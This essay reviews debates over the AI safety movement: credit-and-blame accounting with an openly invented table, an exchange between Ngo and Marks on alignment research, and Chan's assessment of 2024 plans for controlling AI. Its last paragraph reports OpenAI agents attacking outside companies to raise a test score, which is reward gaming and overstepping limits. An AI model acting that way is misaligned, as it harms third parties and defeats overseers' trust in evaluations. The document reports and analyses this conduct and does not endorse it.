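The argument over "capacity-building" in March 2026 produced a rule that both sides could accept. Anyone who blames the movement for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic must also credit it with the response to AI risk, including the laws, the institutes and the research, and vice versa.

Breaking the rule can determine the conclusion. Suppose a broad count of the movement includes everyone who acted on fear of AI, including the founders of AI companies, and a narrow count includes only people outside those companies. The points below are invented.

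| Way of counting | Harm | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad count for both | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Narrow count for both | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Broad count for harm, narrow for good | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Narrow count for harm, broad for good | 2 | 9 | +7 |

The two fair counts differ by 4 points and the two unfair ones by 12, although nobody has disputed the facts. Critics use the third row when they blame the movement for ChatGPT but call Anthropic's interpretability research a company project. Defenders use the fourth when they count the 1,100 signatures on the July letter as the movement's but insist that the signers don't represent the movement when they train new models.

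Credit and blame should also both take into account what would have happened anyway. One reader of *What just happened?* described the belief that speeding everything up makes it safer as "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people assume that their good effects depended on them and their bad ones didn't. If a close rival would soon have made the same advance, that limits the movement's blame for speeding it up. Likewise, if the EU would have regulated large models within two years of ChatGPT anyway, the movement deserves credit for at most two years of regulation.

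The movement's achievements are also hard to count because some of them only offset harm it caused. If the movement made AI dangerous a year sooner and then helped to pass a law a year sooner, the public may be no better off. Comparing everything that happened with what would have happened without the movement avoids counting the law as a gain while ignoring the harm. Without the movement, AI would probably have come somewhat later, with fewer competing developers and almost nobody preparing for it. That would probably have been worse if the delay had been short, but with five more years, universities and governments might have noticed the problem on their own.

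Any such account also leaves out what people chose not to share. *What just happened?* mentions that MIRI stopped publishing most of its research because it might have helped others build AI. It also describes a researcher known as Janus, who knew more than a year before most of the field that models do better when asked to reason step by step, and apparently kept fairly quiet about it. Delays like these count in the movement's favor, but nobody can tally the ones that stayed secret.

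### The exchange between Ngo and Marks

Ngo and Marks had the most careful argument about this in August 2026, in the comments on Ngo's essay *What just happened?* Ngo argues that reasoning about marginal impact, meaning the difference one more project or person makes, let people in the movement justify almost anything, because there is always some possible future in which the project they like would help. He compares them to investors who say the market is a bubble but buy anyway, planning to sell just before it bursts, and so make the bubble bigger.

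Marks said he follows much the same policy as Christiano and would have made the same choices, so if those choices made the world worse, he should change what he does. But he didn't think Ngo had shown that they did. Ngo had listed the ways alignment research made AI more profitable, and seemed to assume that its benefits were close to zero rather than measuring them.

Marks accepted that alignment research helps to sell AI, but he thought this was nearly inevitable, because even a method that solves a deep problem will usually improve the product too. A list of commercial benefits therefore can't settle whether the research was worthwhile. As evidence that the research had helped, he said that current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, largely because they refrain. He hopes each generation of AI will be safe and useful enough to help researchers make the next one safe, in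 which case even small improvements matter.

Ngo repeated that nobody can judge alternative histories well enough to measure the benefits. He agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of that to luck. He also thought Marks's plan had no good warning signal, because a company can't tell how close an AI is to taking over until it has taken over.

He then compared AI development to the years before 1914. Each European government could give a fairly sensible reason to arm, such as catching up with Britain or preparing for a rising Germany, but together their actions led to catastrophe. In AI, he wrote, the people at the most crucial points of the war machine tend to have a banner saying "SAFETY" above their desks and can fluently explain how they are calming things down.

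Marks answered that this is a good criticism of people who want their favourite company to win. He saw himself more as a medic, or as an engineer who makes weapons more accurate to spare civilians and knows that this also helps the army. As a test, he suggested that work probably isn't just a way to get ahead if the researcher would be glad for every company to have the results. But he admitted that he had been publishing less, partly because some of his work made Anthropic's models more valuable, and that this might be a bad sign.

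Ngo liked the story of the engineer and extended it. In his version, a group sees the war coming in 1905 and talks so much about terrible new weapons that the great powers open laboratories to build them. The group's leaders join the laboratories and work on accuracy. Their success attracts a lot of money, and newcomers who care about peace assume they should work on accuracy too. Ngo considers such a group dead, because it can no longer tell people who want to prevent the war from people who are making excuses.

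Marks first took this to mean that he should stop calling his work "AI safety". He preferred to stay out of disputes over labels, but he gave advice that Ngo's readers might not expect from someone at Anthropic. He thought speeding up a favourite company was very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world, and he recommended METR, government institutes and independent research groups, as well as company safety teams. Ngo said the label was secondary. He wanted to know whether people were using a kind of reasoning that money and status easily corrupt. The two agreed to continue in person.

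Ngo and Marks each make a point the other didn't answer. Ngo is right that a long series of individually sensible choices can add up to something nobody involved wanted, and the history of RLHF and GPT-3 fits that description fairly well. But if nobody can judge alternative histories, he can't know that the overall effect was bad either, and in his story of 1905 he assumes that it was. Marks is right that the benefits need measuring, but his own evidence, that models mostly don't cause damage, is weak. That might be the result of safety research, of learning from human writing, or of commercial training that any company would have done.

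### Which plans of 2024 worked?

A few months earlier, Chan had attempted part of the assessment Marks wanted. His series of posts described the plan that he and many colleagues had believed in two years before. The movement would buy time, mainly through companies' promises to pause if their models became dangerous. It would develop AI good enough to double or triple the speed of research, and control it with methods that only had to work for a while. Then it would use that AI to solve the remaining problems. Hardly anyone worked out how to do the last step. One reader objected that this was the plan of one circle in Berkeley, and that other people had been pursuing different ones.

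By April 2026, Chan thought several parts had failed. The voluntary promises looked unlikely to hold. AI was advancing fast enough that he couldn't rule out the full automation of programming by 2028. The most ambitious research, including attempts to understand networks completely, had not produced a breakthrough. President Trump's administration openly opposed AI safety. Anthropic had absorbed more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so the movement hardly existed independently of it. Some readers thought this last claim was exaggerated, especially for work on policy and public opinion.

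Other parts had held up better than he expected. Simple, practical alignment methods kept working on more capable models. The models were bad at acting secretly, and nobody had seen one deliberately sabotage a company's work or pursue a consistent goal of its own. Anthropic, which many people had expected to fall behind, was building some of the best models in the world. Chan counted this as good news because several of the movement's plans depended on it, though it is good news only for people who think Anthropic uses its position well.

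Both lists were soon out of date. In July a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies to improve a test score, which made the practical methods look much less reliable than they had in April. By the end of September the White House, which Chan had almost given up on, had published an accord on superintelligence. According to Amodei, the accord recommended outside evaluators across the industry.
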